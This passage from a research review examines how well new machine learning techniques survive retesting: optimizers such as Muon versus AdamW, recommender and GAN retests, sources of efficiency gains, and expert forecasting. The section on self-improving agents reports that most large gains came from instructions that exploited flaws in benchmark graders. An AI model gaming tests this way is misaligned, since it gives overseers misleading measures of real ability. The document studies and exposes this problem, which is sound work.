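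To treat the optimizers equally, the team varied one hyperparameter at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change did. They tuned every optimizer this way in six combinations of model size and data, then retuned only the most sensitive hyperparameters in six more. A full search at 1.2 billion parameters would have taken too much compute, so they predicted the best settings from the trend at smaller sizes. They checked one such prediction for AdamW, and the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the full search's result. Separate tuning mattered because even similar optimizers can need different settings. For example, Lion did best with a weight decay (λ in the rule above) of about 0.6, compared with about 0.1 for AdamW.

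The team measured speed in tokens of training text. For each model size they fitted a curve for AdamW,

L(D) = αD^(−B) + β,

where L is the loss after D tokens, and calculated how many tokens AdamW would need to match a rival. If the rival reaches a certain loss after 10 billion tokens and AdamW needs 13 billion, the speedup is 1.3.

| Optimizer | Earlier claim | Retest, up to 0.5 billion parameters | Retest, 1.2 billion parameters |
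|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 2 | About 1.3 | About 1.1 |
| SOAP | 1.4 | About 1.3 | About 1.1 |
| MARS | 2 | Below 1.2 | Not tested |
| Cautious AdamW | 2 | Below 1.2 | Not tested |
| Sophia | 2 | No significant gain | Not tested |

No optimizer was more than about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The SOAP paper, which had tuned its baseline separately, had made the most accurate claim. Seven of the ten rivals were generally faster than AdamW on the smaller models, so the success rate is 70 per cent if any gain counts and zero if success means doubling the speed. The 70 per cent rate is higher than that of the Transformer changes Google retested in 2021, of which 29 per cent lowered the loss. But most of the optimizers were already well known, which may have raised the rate.

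The gains shrank as the models grew, and at 1.2 billion parameters they no longer led to better benchmark results. Across ten tests, the model trained with AdamW on 193 billion tokens averaged 67.15 per cent and the one trained with Muon averaged 66.98. From 16 runs, Wen and colleagues predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters if each model had about 20 tokens of training text per parameter. That ratio comes from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study and is a common guideline for efficient training. A 7-billion-parameter model would be almost six times as large as the largest one they trained.

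Counting tokens also makes Muon look somewhat better than it is, because each of its steps takes longer. Wen and colleagues cite evidence that a good implementation keeps the extra time below 10 per cent, but a full 10 per cent would cancel a speedup of 1.1. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) trained small language and vision models on a single chip with Muon's reference code. Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 comparisons on equal data. When compared by training time, Muon still did better on vision, but AdamW did better on language because Muon's calculations took up more than half of the training time. That share would be much smaller in a large run, because the extra computation in a Muon step doesn't depend on the number of tokens in the batch.

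### The dispute over batch size

Another careful benchmark produced a different ranking. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) tested 11 methods and trained about 2,900 models. On their largest standard Transformer, with 720 million parameters, AdEMAMix and MARS performed best, ahead of Muon. AdEMAMix adds a second, slower average of the gradient to AdamW, and MARS corrects each gradient to reduce noise.

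Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to batch size, the number of tokens the network processes before each update. Small batches give noisy gradients, so methods that average out noise should do well with them. Semenov and colleagues did their most thorough tuning with batches of roughly 20,000 and 100,000 tokens, whereas Wen and colleagues never used fewer than 400,000. The batch sizes probably differed because of hardware. Wen's team had 128 chips, which only large batches could use fully, and Semenov's seems to have used between one and eight more powerful ones.

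This explanation doesn't fit all the results. MARS did poorly with the smallest batches and improved with larger ones, the opposite of what the explanation predicts. The 720-million-parameter models also used batches of about a million tokens, well within the range that Wen and colleagues recommend. For those runs, Wen's team point instead to learning rates. They had generally found that rates of 0.004 to 0.008 worked best, while Semenov's team used 0.001 to 0.002. Wen's team never tested AdEMAMix, so their study can't show whether it deserved first place.

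The ranking also changed with the length of training. With the smallest batches, a version of Muon with weight decay led after a billion tokens, but in longer runs AdEMAMix led and AdamW rose to second. The leading optimizers are close enough that reasonable choices of batch size, learning rate and training length can determine which performs best. Still, both teams found that some rivals modestly outperformed a tuned AdamW.

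### Muon in very large models

Moonshot AI, the company behind Kimi, scaled Muon up to models with billions of parameters in 2025. Its researchers reported that Muon matched AdamW's final loss with about 52 per cent of the computation, a figure that *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) cites. The retests suggest a much smaller advantage, but several laboratories have since used Muon for their main models.

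| Model | Release | Total parameters | Version of Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | MuonClip |
| GLM-4.5 | July 2025 | 355 billion | Muon |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 744 billion | Muon Split |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | Muon with a ten-pass calculation |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | Per-Head Muon |

Nearly all of these teams modified Muon. Kimi's developers found that it could make training unstable, so they added a step that stops attention scores from growing too large. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that training on 15.5 trillion tokens then ran without any sudden jumps in the loss. GLM's developers found that their models did worse with latent attention than with grouped-query attention. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that applying Muon separately to the weights of each attention head closed most of the gap, raising the score on BBH, a set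 of difficult reasoning tasks, from 48.9 to 51.8. Kimi's developers adopted a similar change for K3. DeepSeek still uses AdamW for several parts of its model, including the layers that take in and predict tokens.

Even a small speedup saves a lot of computation in a run of this size. If Muon were 1.1 times as fast as AdamW, Kimi's developers would have needed about 17 trillion tokens with AdamW to match what K2 learned from 15.5 trillion. Muon also seems to work better with very large batches, which let more chips work at the same time. Khona and colleagues at NVIDIA trained models with up to 72 billion parameters on trillions of tokens and found that Muon and SOAP consistently beat AdamW. Both still worked well with batches of up to 100 million tokens, a size at which AdamW deteriorated. Large batches are more useful in models with expert layers. If the router sends each token to 8 of 256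 experts, each expert processes only about 3 per cent of the batch, and only the shared parts of the network are trained on all of it.

These results make the forecast that Muon would fall behind at 7 billion parameters look too pessimistic, but they don't directly refute it. The forecast was for a model trained on about 140 billion tokens, and NVIDIA's 8-billion-parameter model would have had at least a trillion. The NVIDIA team also carried learning rates from one optimizer to another by matching the size of the updates. This takes less compute than tuning each optimizer separately, but some of AdamW's deficit could come from less suitable settings.

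An optimizer that lowers the loss during pretraining may produce a model that does worse after fine-tuning, the further training that prepares it for particular tasks. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, found that AdamW overtakes Muon after fine-tuning once there is enough pretraining data, and that larger models reach this point with fewer tokens per parameter. They suggest that AdamW then leaves a wider gap between the model's score for the correct answer and its scores for wrong ones, relative to how much the wrong scores vary, so fine-tuning does less damage. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) reports the opposite for models with 1.2 billion parameters and eight times the Chinchilla amount of data. After fine-tuning, models that used Muon throughout solved 33.8 per cent of a set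 of school mathematics problems, compared with 27.8 per cent for those that used AdamW throughout. Both findings could be right if the reversal needs still more data or depends on the fine-tuning task.

Muon is two years old. All five models in the table come from Chinese companies that publish their methods, and developers of the leading closed models don't say which optimizer they use. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), most software frameworks still default to AdamW. A rater in late 2026 could fairly call Muon standard in one niche, the pretraining of very large open-weight models.

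### Similar retests in other areas

Recommender systems, which suggest films or products, had one of the worst results. In 2019 Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach examined 18 neural recommendation methods from leading conferences and could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort. Simple methods, such as suggesting what similar customers had bought, often beat six of the seven. The seventh beat the simple methods but didn't consistently beat a well-tuned linear model. Even if the seventh counts as a success, the success rate was 14 per cent of the methods they could reproduce, or 6 per cent of all 18.

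Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together so that, for instance, a shop can find products that match a photograph. Papers had reported accuracy more than double that of methods from a decade earlier. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) retested more than a dozen training objectives with the same network and tuning procedure, and found the newer ones only marginally better than two old ones. Some earlier papers had compared a new objective on a stronger network with an old objective on a weaker one. Many had also used the test images to decide when to stop training, which inflates the final score.

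Researchers in domain generalization try to make a model work on kinds of data it hasn't seen, such as paintings after training on photographs and sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared 13 specialised methods with ordinary training on the pooled data. Averaged across seven datasets, none of the specialised methods beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point.

Generative adversarial networks had a similar record. Lucic and colleagues (2018) compared the original method with several well-known successors and found that most reached similar scores with enough tuning and random restarts. No successor consistently beat a version of the original introduced in 2014. These results are weak evidence about generative adversarial networks as a whole, which remained the leading way to generate images for another three years.

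Reinforcement learning for language models has faced the same criticism more recently. Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) re-evaluated published reasoning models under common conditions and found much smaller gains from reinforcement learning than the models' developers had reported, while gains from fine-tuning on worked solutions held up better. One popular test, the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 percentage points.

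### Self-improving agents

The largest retest of this kind covers methods meant to let AI agents improve themselves. The language model's weights stay fixed while a program repeatedly proposes changes to the agent's instructions, stored notes or tools, tests the revised agent, and keeps the changes that score higher. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven such methods with six language models. The improvement process was run 1,030 times, and the resulting agents made more than two million attempts at tasks.

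In nine earlier papers, which reported 171 results, the new method led its closest competitor by a median of 3.4 percentage points. None of the results came with an estimate of variation, and only six were averages over more than one run of the improvement process. To detect a true difference Δ with 80 per cent probability, at the usual 5 per cent threshold, a team needs about

N = 2 × (2.8 / Δ)² × s²

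runs of each method, where s is the standard deviation of a single run's score. With a difference of 3.4 points and a standard deviation of 4.1, N is 23. That is the number Zeng and colleagues give for Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands on a computer. With one run per method, a researcher would correctly pick the best of four methods on that benchmark only 33 per cent of the time, when a blind guess would succeed 25 per cent of the time.

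Some reported gains were far too large to be noise, so the researchers examined the biggest ones on 12 benchmarks. They chose the accumulated instruction that seemed most responsible for each gain and added only that sentence to the original agent. This reproduced a median of 90 per cent of the gain. The added sentence usually helped the agent work around a flaw in the test, such as a grader that accepted only one format for a correct answer. When the researchers repaired the tests, for example by grading answers on their meaning, the median gain fell from 17.6 to 0.8 percentage points.

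That fall applies to the largest reported gains, which the team chose to examine, and gains in a random sample of results might shrink less. On some repaired tests, the original agent already did so well that it had little room to improve. The methods also produced some useful changes. Among 100 proposed additions to an agent's instructions, the best ones for each task were better by about three points more than chance would explain. But the usual ways of choosing between two proposals picked the better one only about half the time.

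### Why first reports exaggerate

Inventors usually know their own method better than the one they hope to replace. Schlotthauer, Kroos and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Training LLMs on a budget*, suggest that this familiarity explains some contradictory claims about optimizers. Lion's inventors found that it beat AdamW, but Sophia's inventors found that AdamW slightly beat Lion and that Sophia beat both. Schlotthauer and colleagues, who invented none of the three, chose each optimizer's settings from 365 combinations on small models and then trained models with 2.7 billion parameters. The results were close, and AdamW did best on the final benchmarks.

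A baseline can be weak even when researchers try to make the comparison fair. Sophia's inventors tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their software didn't fully shuffle the training text. According to Wen and colleagues, this made AdamW's best learning rate much lower than it would have been with properly shuffled text. Comparing optimizers before training ends can also mislead, because developers usually reduce the learning rate towards the end, and the order of two optimizers can reverse during that phase.

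Unequal tuning can mislead a whole field. Lipton and Steinhardt's *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* describes how Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2018) retested a series of advances in language modelling that researchers had credited to elaborate new network designs. With equal tuning, a nearly unmodified LSTM from 1997 performed best. Lipton and Steinhardt blame peer review in part, because reviewers favour technical novelty. A paper about better tuning of an old method is hard to publish, so researchers have a reason to present several new components without testing which of them produced the gain.

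However, the amount of tuning affects which optimizer a retest favours. In the small-scale comparison of Muon and AdamW, the researchers calculated how each would perform with a single setting chosen at random from a fixed list. On their measure of performance over the whole run, Muon would fall 13.7 per cent short of its best result and AdamW only 7.5 per cent. A retest with little tuning would therefore favour AdamW, and one with extensive tuning would favour Muon. Which comparison is more useful depends on how much tuning a typical team can do.

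Too few runs make the problem worse, because researchers tend to publish the version that scored highest. Suppose a team invents ten variants that perform the same as the baseline and tests each once. On average, the best of the ten will score about 1.5 standard deviations above its true level. With a standard deviation of 4.1 points, it will appear to beat the baseline by more than six points.

Weak testing is still common. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) coded 90 studies that described their systems as recursively self-improving, meaning that each improvement should help to produce the next. Only 22 per cent repeated the full improvement process at least twice and checked the results independently, and 60 per cent tested the final system on tasks that had not been used to choose the changes. They also cite an earlier review of 769 machine translation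 papers, which found that researchers increasingly relied on differences in BLEU scores without testing whether chance could explain them.

### Which methods get retested

Researchers seldom spend months retesting a method that everyone already trusts. The Google team began its 2021 retest because so few changes to the Transformer had caught on, and Zeng and colleagues investigated methods that seemed to work in one paper and fail in the next. A retest that overturns a field's results also attracts more attention than one that confirms them, so disappointing findings are probably easier to publish.

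This selection could make the success rate in retests much lower than the rate among all published methods. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 published methods work, and that researchers retest 10 per cent of those but 40 per cent of the other 700, because the failures had already aroused suspicion. They would retest 30 good methods and 280 bad ones. Even if every retest gave the correct answer, just under 10 per cent of the retested methods would succeed, compared with 30 per cent of all the published methods.

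Retests are also biased in the opposite direction, because a method has to be well known and reasonably easy to run before anyone can retest it. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues had to leave out 11 of their 18 recommendation methods because they couldn't reproduce them, and such methods are unlikely to do better than the rest. Nobody has measured which bias is stronger.

Some methods that fail may also be worth testing again. Attention residuals, which let a layer draw selectively on the outputs of earlier layers, did badly in the 2026 retest of Transformer changes, where they were called AttnRes. Kimi then made them one of the two main design changes in K3, a model about 900 times as large as the biggest in that retest. K3 differs from its predecessor in many other ways, so its success doesn't prove that attention residuals help, but a capable team with a lot of money at stake judged them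 worth using.

Selecting methods at random would remove most of this uncertainty. A team could take all the papers from one conference that proposed a new training method, pick 30 at random, and retest their methods with equal tuning and several runs each. None of the retests described here used randomly selected methods, so their success rates can't be generalized to the whole field.

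## What the survivors had in common, and whether anyone could tell in advance

An average success rate doesn't help a laboratory choose between two new techniques, but a feature that lasting techniques shared could, if it was visible before they succeeded. Researchers have proposed three candidates: the ability to exploit more computation, a good fit with existing hardware, and simplicity. Each accounts for some famous successes but has clear exceptions.

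### Methods that exploit more computation

The best-known explanation comes from *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. It argues that general methods able to use more computation win in the long run, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers tend to plan as though their budget were fixed, in which case the obvious way to improve a program is to build in human knowledge of the task. This often works for a while, but then much more computation becomes available and a more general method overtakes the specialised one. One of Sutton's examples is chess, where massive search beat programs built around human understanding of the game.

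The wait can be short. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that computing budgets for notable models have grown about 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, budgets would grow almost 70-fold during a three-year project.

The 2012 image-recognition contest fits the argument well, since a network that learned its own features beat systems with hand-designed ones. Gradient boosting fits poorly, because it needs little computation and is still a common first choice for large tables of data. Using more computation also doesn't guarantee success. The Universal Transformer runs the same block of layers many times, yet it did worse than the ordinary Transformer in Google's 2021 retest.

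Sutton's argument is also hard to apply in advance. Almost any network can use more computation, so the useful comparison is how much each one improves with it. Researchers usually find that out only by training a network at several sizes, as Tay and colleagues did with their ten designs.

### Methods that fit the hardware

An idea can also succeed because it suits the available chips and software, even if a rival idea is better. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) named this effect and used neural networks as the main example. Ordinary processors are good at varied instructions but fetch data from memory through a narrow channel. Neural networks mostly multiply large matrices, which overloads that channel. Graphics chips, designed for video games and animation, can do many simple multiplications at once. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised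 cats. A year later, another team solved the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

Programming languages had a similar effect. Until the mid-1990s, students of AI learned LISP and Prolog, which suited programs made of logical rules. Writing a neural network in either was awkward, and most people who wanted one had to use lower-level languages.

Capsule networks are a good example of a loser in this lottery. Hooker cites a 2019 study by Barham and Isard, who found that the unusual operations in these networks ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on the specialised chips commonly used for training. Capsule networks were also less accurate than conventional ones on colour photographs, so hardware may not have been the only reason they failed.

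LSTM is a clear exception. Each of its steps depends on the one before, so it leaves much of a graphics chip's capacity unused. It still became standard for translation, years after laboratories had started using such chips. Its inefficient use of the chips later helped the Transformer displace it.

Hooker concedes that the argument is hard to test, because nobody can rerun history with different chips. One of Hooker's forecasts is easier to check. In 2020 Hooker expected the next few generations of chips or software to support two ways of compressing a network: deleting the individual weights that matter least, wherever they are, and storing different weights with different precision. Low-precision numbers have since become routine, but mainstream graphics chips mostly speed up a network with deleted weights only if the deletions follow a regular pattern, such as two in every four weights.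 The forecast was only partly right, even though Hooker understood the hardware well and both methods already worked.

The hardware lottery can also favor methods that have already won it. Hooker reports that a new generation of chip typically costs $30–80 million, takes two to three years to develop, and pays for itself only if people use it for more than three years. Chip makers therefore design for methods that are already popular. Text diffusion writes a passage by repeatedly refining the whole of it. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the concern that chips designed around Transformers could hold this method back even if it would eventually work better.

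Hooker also argues more generally that so few ideas last because a breakthrough needs several things to go right and fails if any one goes wrong. Suppose a technique needs suitable chips, good software, enough data, a fair test and a team willing to adopt it. If each independently has a 60 per cent chance, only about 8 per cent of techniques will have all five.

### Simple changes

Engineers are more likely to try a technique if they can add it to a working system without redesigning the rest. SwiGLU and RMSNorm fit this explanation, since each replaces one small part of a Transformer and takes a few lines of code. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) lists the changes that entered the standard open recipes for language models between 2019 and 2025. The list includes SwiGLU, RMSNorm, rotary encoding, better optimizers, a learning rate that rises and then falls, QK-Norm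 and cleaner starting values for the weights. All of these changes leave the overall design intact.

Expert layers are much harder to add. They need a lot of communication between chips and a way to stop the router from sending most tokens to the same few experts. Yet all the large open-weight models examined earlier use them. The Transformer wasn't a drop-in change either, since it replaced the whole recurrent network.

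Many techniques that failed were just as simple as the survivors. Google's 2021 retest included several activations without gates, such as ELU and softplus, which were at least as easy to add as SwiGLU but brought no improvement. Simplicity may help a technique get tried, but it is a poor predictor of whether the technique will work.

All three explanations also rely on cases whose outcomes were already known. To test them properly, raters would have to score a group of new techniques on how much they gain from extra computation, how well they fit current chips and how much effort they take to add, then wait to see which lasted. Nobody appears to have done this.

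### Where the efficiency gains came from

Another way to find out which techniques mattered is to measure how much each one improved efficiency. Researchers usually express this gain as a compute multiplier, so a method that needs a tenth of the computation to reach the same performance has a multiplier of 10. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that all the improvements in language models between 2012 and 2023 had a combined multiplier of about 22,000.

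Gundlach and colleagues tried to find which techniques produced that figure. They trained small Transformers, changing one component at a time, and found that most changes to activations, position encodings, normalization and optimizers had multipliers below 2. The gains also overlapped. The separate multipliers, including the one for replacing the LSTM, multiply to 21.7, but a model with all the changes had a multiplier of only 7.9.

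The team then compared LSTMs and modern Transformers at several sizes. On an easy target, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less computation. On a harder one, which called for larger models, it needed 29 times less. The reason is that the Transformer's loss falls faster as computation grows. Suppose that, apart from a part that no model can remove, the loss is aC^(−α) for the LSTM and bC^(−β) for the Transformer, where C is the computation. The multiplier is then

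f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1 − α/β).

If β is larger than α, the multiplier grows with C. With a hypothetical α/β of 0.8, 100 times more computation would make the multiplier about 2.5 times larger. Most later changes to the Transformer had little effect on β, so their multipliers stayed roughly constant.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to about 1.3 × 10²² arithmetic operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, and reached the following estimates. The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply.

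| Source of the gain | Multiplier at the 2023 budget | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the LSTM with the Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The rebalancing changed how developers divided computation between model size and training text. In a 2020 study, Jared Kaplan and others had advised them to put most of any extra computation into larger models. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study found that they should increase the amount of training text as fast as model size.

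On this account, two innovations produced 88 per cent of the gain, and a long list of others produced the rest. A tally of surviving techniques would count the Transformer and RMSNorm equally, although the Transformer contributed far more. Progress can therefore be rapid even when a very small share of techniques survives, provided that a few of the survivors bring large enough gains.

The exact shares are uncertain. The largest model in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, so the figure of 352 rests on a long extrapolation. The two big innovations still accounted for most of the logarithmic gain when the team varied the difference in slope by up to 25 per cent. But few people have looked for better settings for large LSTMs, and these could narrow the gap. The total also falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5, and better data or many small changes might explain the shortfall.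 The study measures only the computation used in training, so it largely leaves out the benefit of a change like RMSNorm, which makes training more stable.

### Gains that small tests can miss

If a technique's advantage grows with scale, an early test may hide it. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some techniques might even harm small models but help large ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates the problem with invented figures for expert layers, which have a multiplier of 1.1 at 10²⁰ operations and 4 at 10²⁵. A laboratory that tested the layers only at the smaller scale could reasonably have dropped them.

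The Transformer itself was easier to spot. Even on the easy target, the modern version was about eight times as efficient as the LSTM, a far bigger lead than any of the small component changes produced. Some of that lead came from refinements made after 2017, but the original already beat the best translation systems when it appeared.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding that past progress favoured large models but suggests another reason for it. Developers knew their budgets were growing, so they may have looked for techniques that would work well at scale. With fixed budgets, they might have found different ones. The lasting techniques would then work well at scale because researchers had selected for that, and working well at scale would be a less reliable sign that a technique will last if budgets stopped growing.

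### The contribution of data

Patel and Han instead divided progress between better data and better model recipes. They paired recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years, trained small models on each pairing, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ operations, better data had a multiplier of 12.0 and better recipes 3.7. Data therefore accounted for about two thirds of the logarithmic gain. Their period began after the Transformer appeared, so the result doesn't conflict with the large share of progress that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to the Transformer.

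They describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent, which would put the combined gain near 44 times (12.0 × 3.7). The best data and recipe together improved efficiency by only 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years. They also warn against dismissing work on models, because much of it made large training runs possible by preventing crashes or saving memory, which small experiments can't measure. Small models may benefit more from carefully chosen text, because they have less capacity to waste.

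*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) made a similar argument a year earlier, though it noted that larger design changes, including latent attention and Muon, had recently begun to spread. If data explains most of the progress, some techniques may have received credit for gains that came from better training text.

Estimates of the overall rate don't settle the matter. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* found that developers need about six times less training computation each year to reach the same capability. But according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, different assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten. Even estimates that agree may measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three figures of roughly three to four times a year, but two are for the cost of training a model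 and one is for the cost of running it.

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities, although computation is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, including some that were the most capable of their time.

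Kaplan didn't specify which techniques produced the progress, but some of it came from reinforcement learning, which studies of pretraining leave out. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities.

Kaplan emphasizes algorithms and the Gundlach team emphasizes computation, but they are partly describing the same growth. By the team's figures, the Transformer's multiplier rose from about 77 at 2017 budgets to 352 at 2023 budgets. One can credit that increase to the technique, because it made the extra computation so productive, or to the computation, because the multiplier would have stayed at 77 without it.

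### Reviewers' scores and later citations

Machine learning conferences ask experts to judge thousands of new papers every year, so their records show how well experts recognise promising work. In 2014 the NeurIPS programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees, and their successors repeated the experiment in 2021. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that in both years a second committee would have replaced about half of the accepted papers. That is better than chance, but not by a wide margin, because the conference accepts roughly a quarter of submissions and random selection would have replaced about three quarters of the accepted papers.

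Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, then followed up on the 2014 papers. They attributed about half of the variation in reviewers' scores to personal judgement. Among the accepted papers, they found no correlation between a paper's score and its citations seven years later. Among 680 rejected papers, which they traced by searching for similar titles with the same lead author, higher scores correlated with more citations. They concluded that reviewers could recognise weak papers but couldn't pick out the best of the good ones.

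The lack of correlation doesn't prove that the scores were worthless, because accepted papers all had fairly high scores, and a narrow range makes any relationship harder to see. Citations are also a poor measure of lasting use, as Trišović's count of language models showed.

### Guessing which idea will test better

A more direct test is to have people predict the result of an experiment. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) used pairs of research ideas with the same goal, such as two ways to get past a chatbot's safeguards, and measured how often experts and language models could tell which had scored better on a set of benchmarks. The 25 experts, all specialists in language processing, were right 48.9 per cent of the time, no better than a coin toss. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on thousands of earlier pairs and able to look up related papers was right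 64.4 per cent of the time on the same questions. Leading models of the time without this training, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did no better than chance.

The expert result is weaker evidence against expert judgement than it looks. The two percentages correspond to 22 and 29 correct answers out of 45, and with so few questions the experts' true accuracy could plausibly be between 35 and 63 per cent. The experts also worked from short descriptions in a wide range of specialities, whereas a laboratory would normally ask people who know the topic well.

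The trained system scored 77 per cent on the full set of published pairs but 63.6 per cent on ideas from unpublished projects. Published papers seldom report that the new method lost, so a system could score higher by recognising which idea a paper was written to promote. The researchers checked that their system wasn't relying on superficial clues such as complexity, but the lower figure is still the better guide to how it would do on new ideas.

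Later research had similar results. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) used public leaderboards to compare research ideas, and found that small models trained to forecast which would do better matched or beat much larger general models. It covered only language processing and did not show that the forecasts help anyone choose projects.

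The correct answers in these tests are mostly results that inventors reported, and controlled retests often shrink or reverse them. A system that learned the published record perfectly would therefore predict first reports, including their exaggerations. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* looks further ahead by ranking papers by how quickly they gather citations, but citations again measure attention more than use.

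### Judging safety proposals

Results are harder to score in AI safety research, where a proposal may have no agreed benchmark. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) therefore tested whether language models share the preferences of experienced safety researchers. The safety researchers scored proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the judgements in which the researchers reported strong confidence, leaving 92 pairs.

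An experienced researcher would agree with the final labels an estimated 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time, which may be no better than guessing. Someone who tossed a coin for each of the 92 pairs would score between 40 and 60 per cent about 95 times in 100, and taking the best score from several models makes a high score by chance more likely.

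The human figure is probably too high for everyday decisions, because the test leaves out pairs on which researchers were unsure. But both the researchers and the model might do better with more time. A reader of the forum post about *TASTE* calculated that researchers spent roughly ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that the model wrote little and had no access to web search.

A more basic limit is that Baig and colleagues measured agreement with experts, not whether the preferred proposals later succeeded. If safety researchers were as bad at predicting results as the language specialists in the 2025 test, a model that matched them perfectly would pick successful proposals no better than a coin toss. Safety researchers may well be better at predicting than those specialists, but nobody has checked their preferences against outcomes.

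### How far to move from the base rate

These accuracy figures can be turned into a rough forecast. Suppose that one technique in ten lasts and that a judge can pick the lasting technique from a pair with probability A. Judging a single technique is harder, because there is nothing to compare it with. If the judge's impressions of lasting and failing techniques follow two bell curves of equal width, the accuracy on a single technique is

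s = Φ(Φ⁻¹(A) / √2),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. With a base rate p, a favourable verdict changes the forecast to

ps / (ps + (1 − p)(1 − s)).

| Accuracy on pairs | Accuracy on one technique | Forecast after a favourable verdict | Forecast after an unfavourable verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 60% | 57% | 13% | 8% |
| 64% | 60% | 14% | 7% |
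| 77% | 70% | 21% | 5% |

The third row is the most realistic for a good forecaster, since the trained system was right about 64 per cent of the time on unpublished ideas. A favourable prediction raises the forecast from 10 to 14 per cent, so the technique will still probably fail. Even that may be too high, because the system predicted benchmark results, and many techniques that do well on benchmarks never become standard practice.

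Asking more people helps only if they bring different information. If three independent judges, each 60 per cent accurate, all approved of a technique, the forecast would rise to 27 per cent. If they had read the same papers and had the same enthusiasms, the forecast should stay near 14 per cent. The NeurIPS follow-up also suggests giving more weight to rejection than to praise, because reviewers were better at spotting weak papers than at ranking strong ones.

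A controlled retest justifies a much larger change in a technique's estimated odds of lasting. All three clear winners of Google's 2021 retest became standard practice, although three is a very small sample. A laboratory that has the resources to run a fair test will probably learn more from it than from another round of expert opinion, particularly if the test covers several model sizes.

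## What became of alignment research agendas

Alignment agendas are too large to retest under controlled conditions, and most aim to control AI systems more capable than any that existed when the work began. The best evidence of how long they last comes from lists that researchers wrote before they knew the outcomes. Three lists from 2020 and 2022 provide a small cohort of agendas, and annual reviews show which ones people were still pursuing in 2023, 2024 and 2025.

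### Three early lists

Rohin Shah, who then edited an alignment newsletter, published the *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* in January 2020. Shah chose from about 500 articles and linked to more than 300. The review barely covers interpretability, which Shah hadn't followed closely.

Later that year Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, gave each of ten research areas a score out of ten for how much it could help prevent AI from causing human extinction or something comparably bad. Critch also scored how neglected each area had been in 2015 and 2020, and forecast how neglected it would be in 2030. Thomas and Eli (2022) spent about 75 hours on *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, which describes 24 groups and approaches and gives frank opinions on most of them.

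The table follows 14 agendas from these lists. It leaves out entries that name only an organisation, and fields such as fairness that mostly have other aims. An agenda counts as standard if leading developers use its methods by default. It counts as standard in a niche if a distinct group still pursues it in roughly its original form, or if developers use it for one bounded purpose. Outputs are papers and posts, and their numbers come from the closest headings in the 2025 annual review. That review ends on 30 November 2025, so the outcomes for late 2026 are judgements.

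| Agenda | List | Proposal | Outputs in 2025 | Outcome | Use by leading developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | Shah, Critch, 2022 | Train a model on people's judgements of its behaviour | 16 | Standard | Yes |
| Interpretability | Critch, 2022 | Work out what a network computes internally | 33 and 44 | Niche | Some audits |
| Externalized reasoning oversight | 2022 | Have a model reason in plain language, and check the reasoning | 17 | Niche | Some monitoring |
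| Agent foundations | Shah, Critch, 2022 | Define goals and agency mathematically | 10 | Niche | No |
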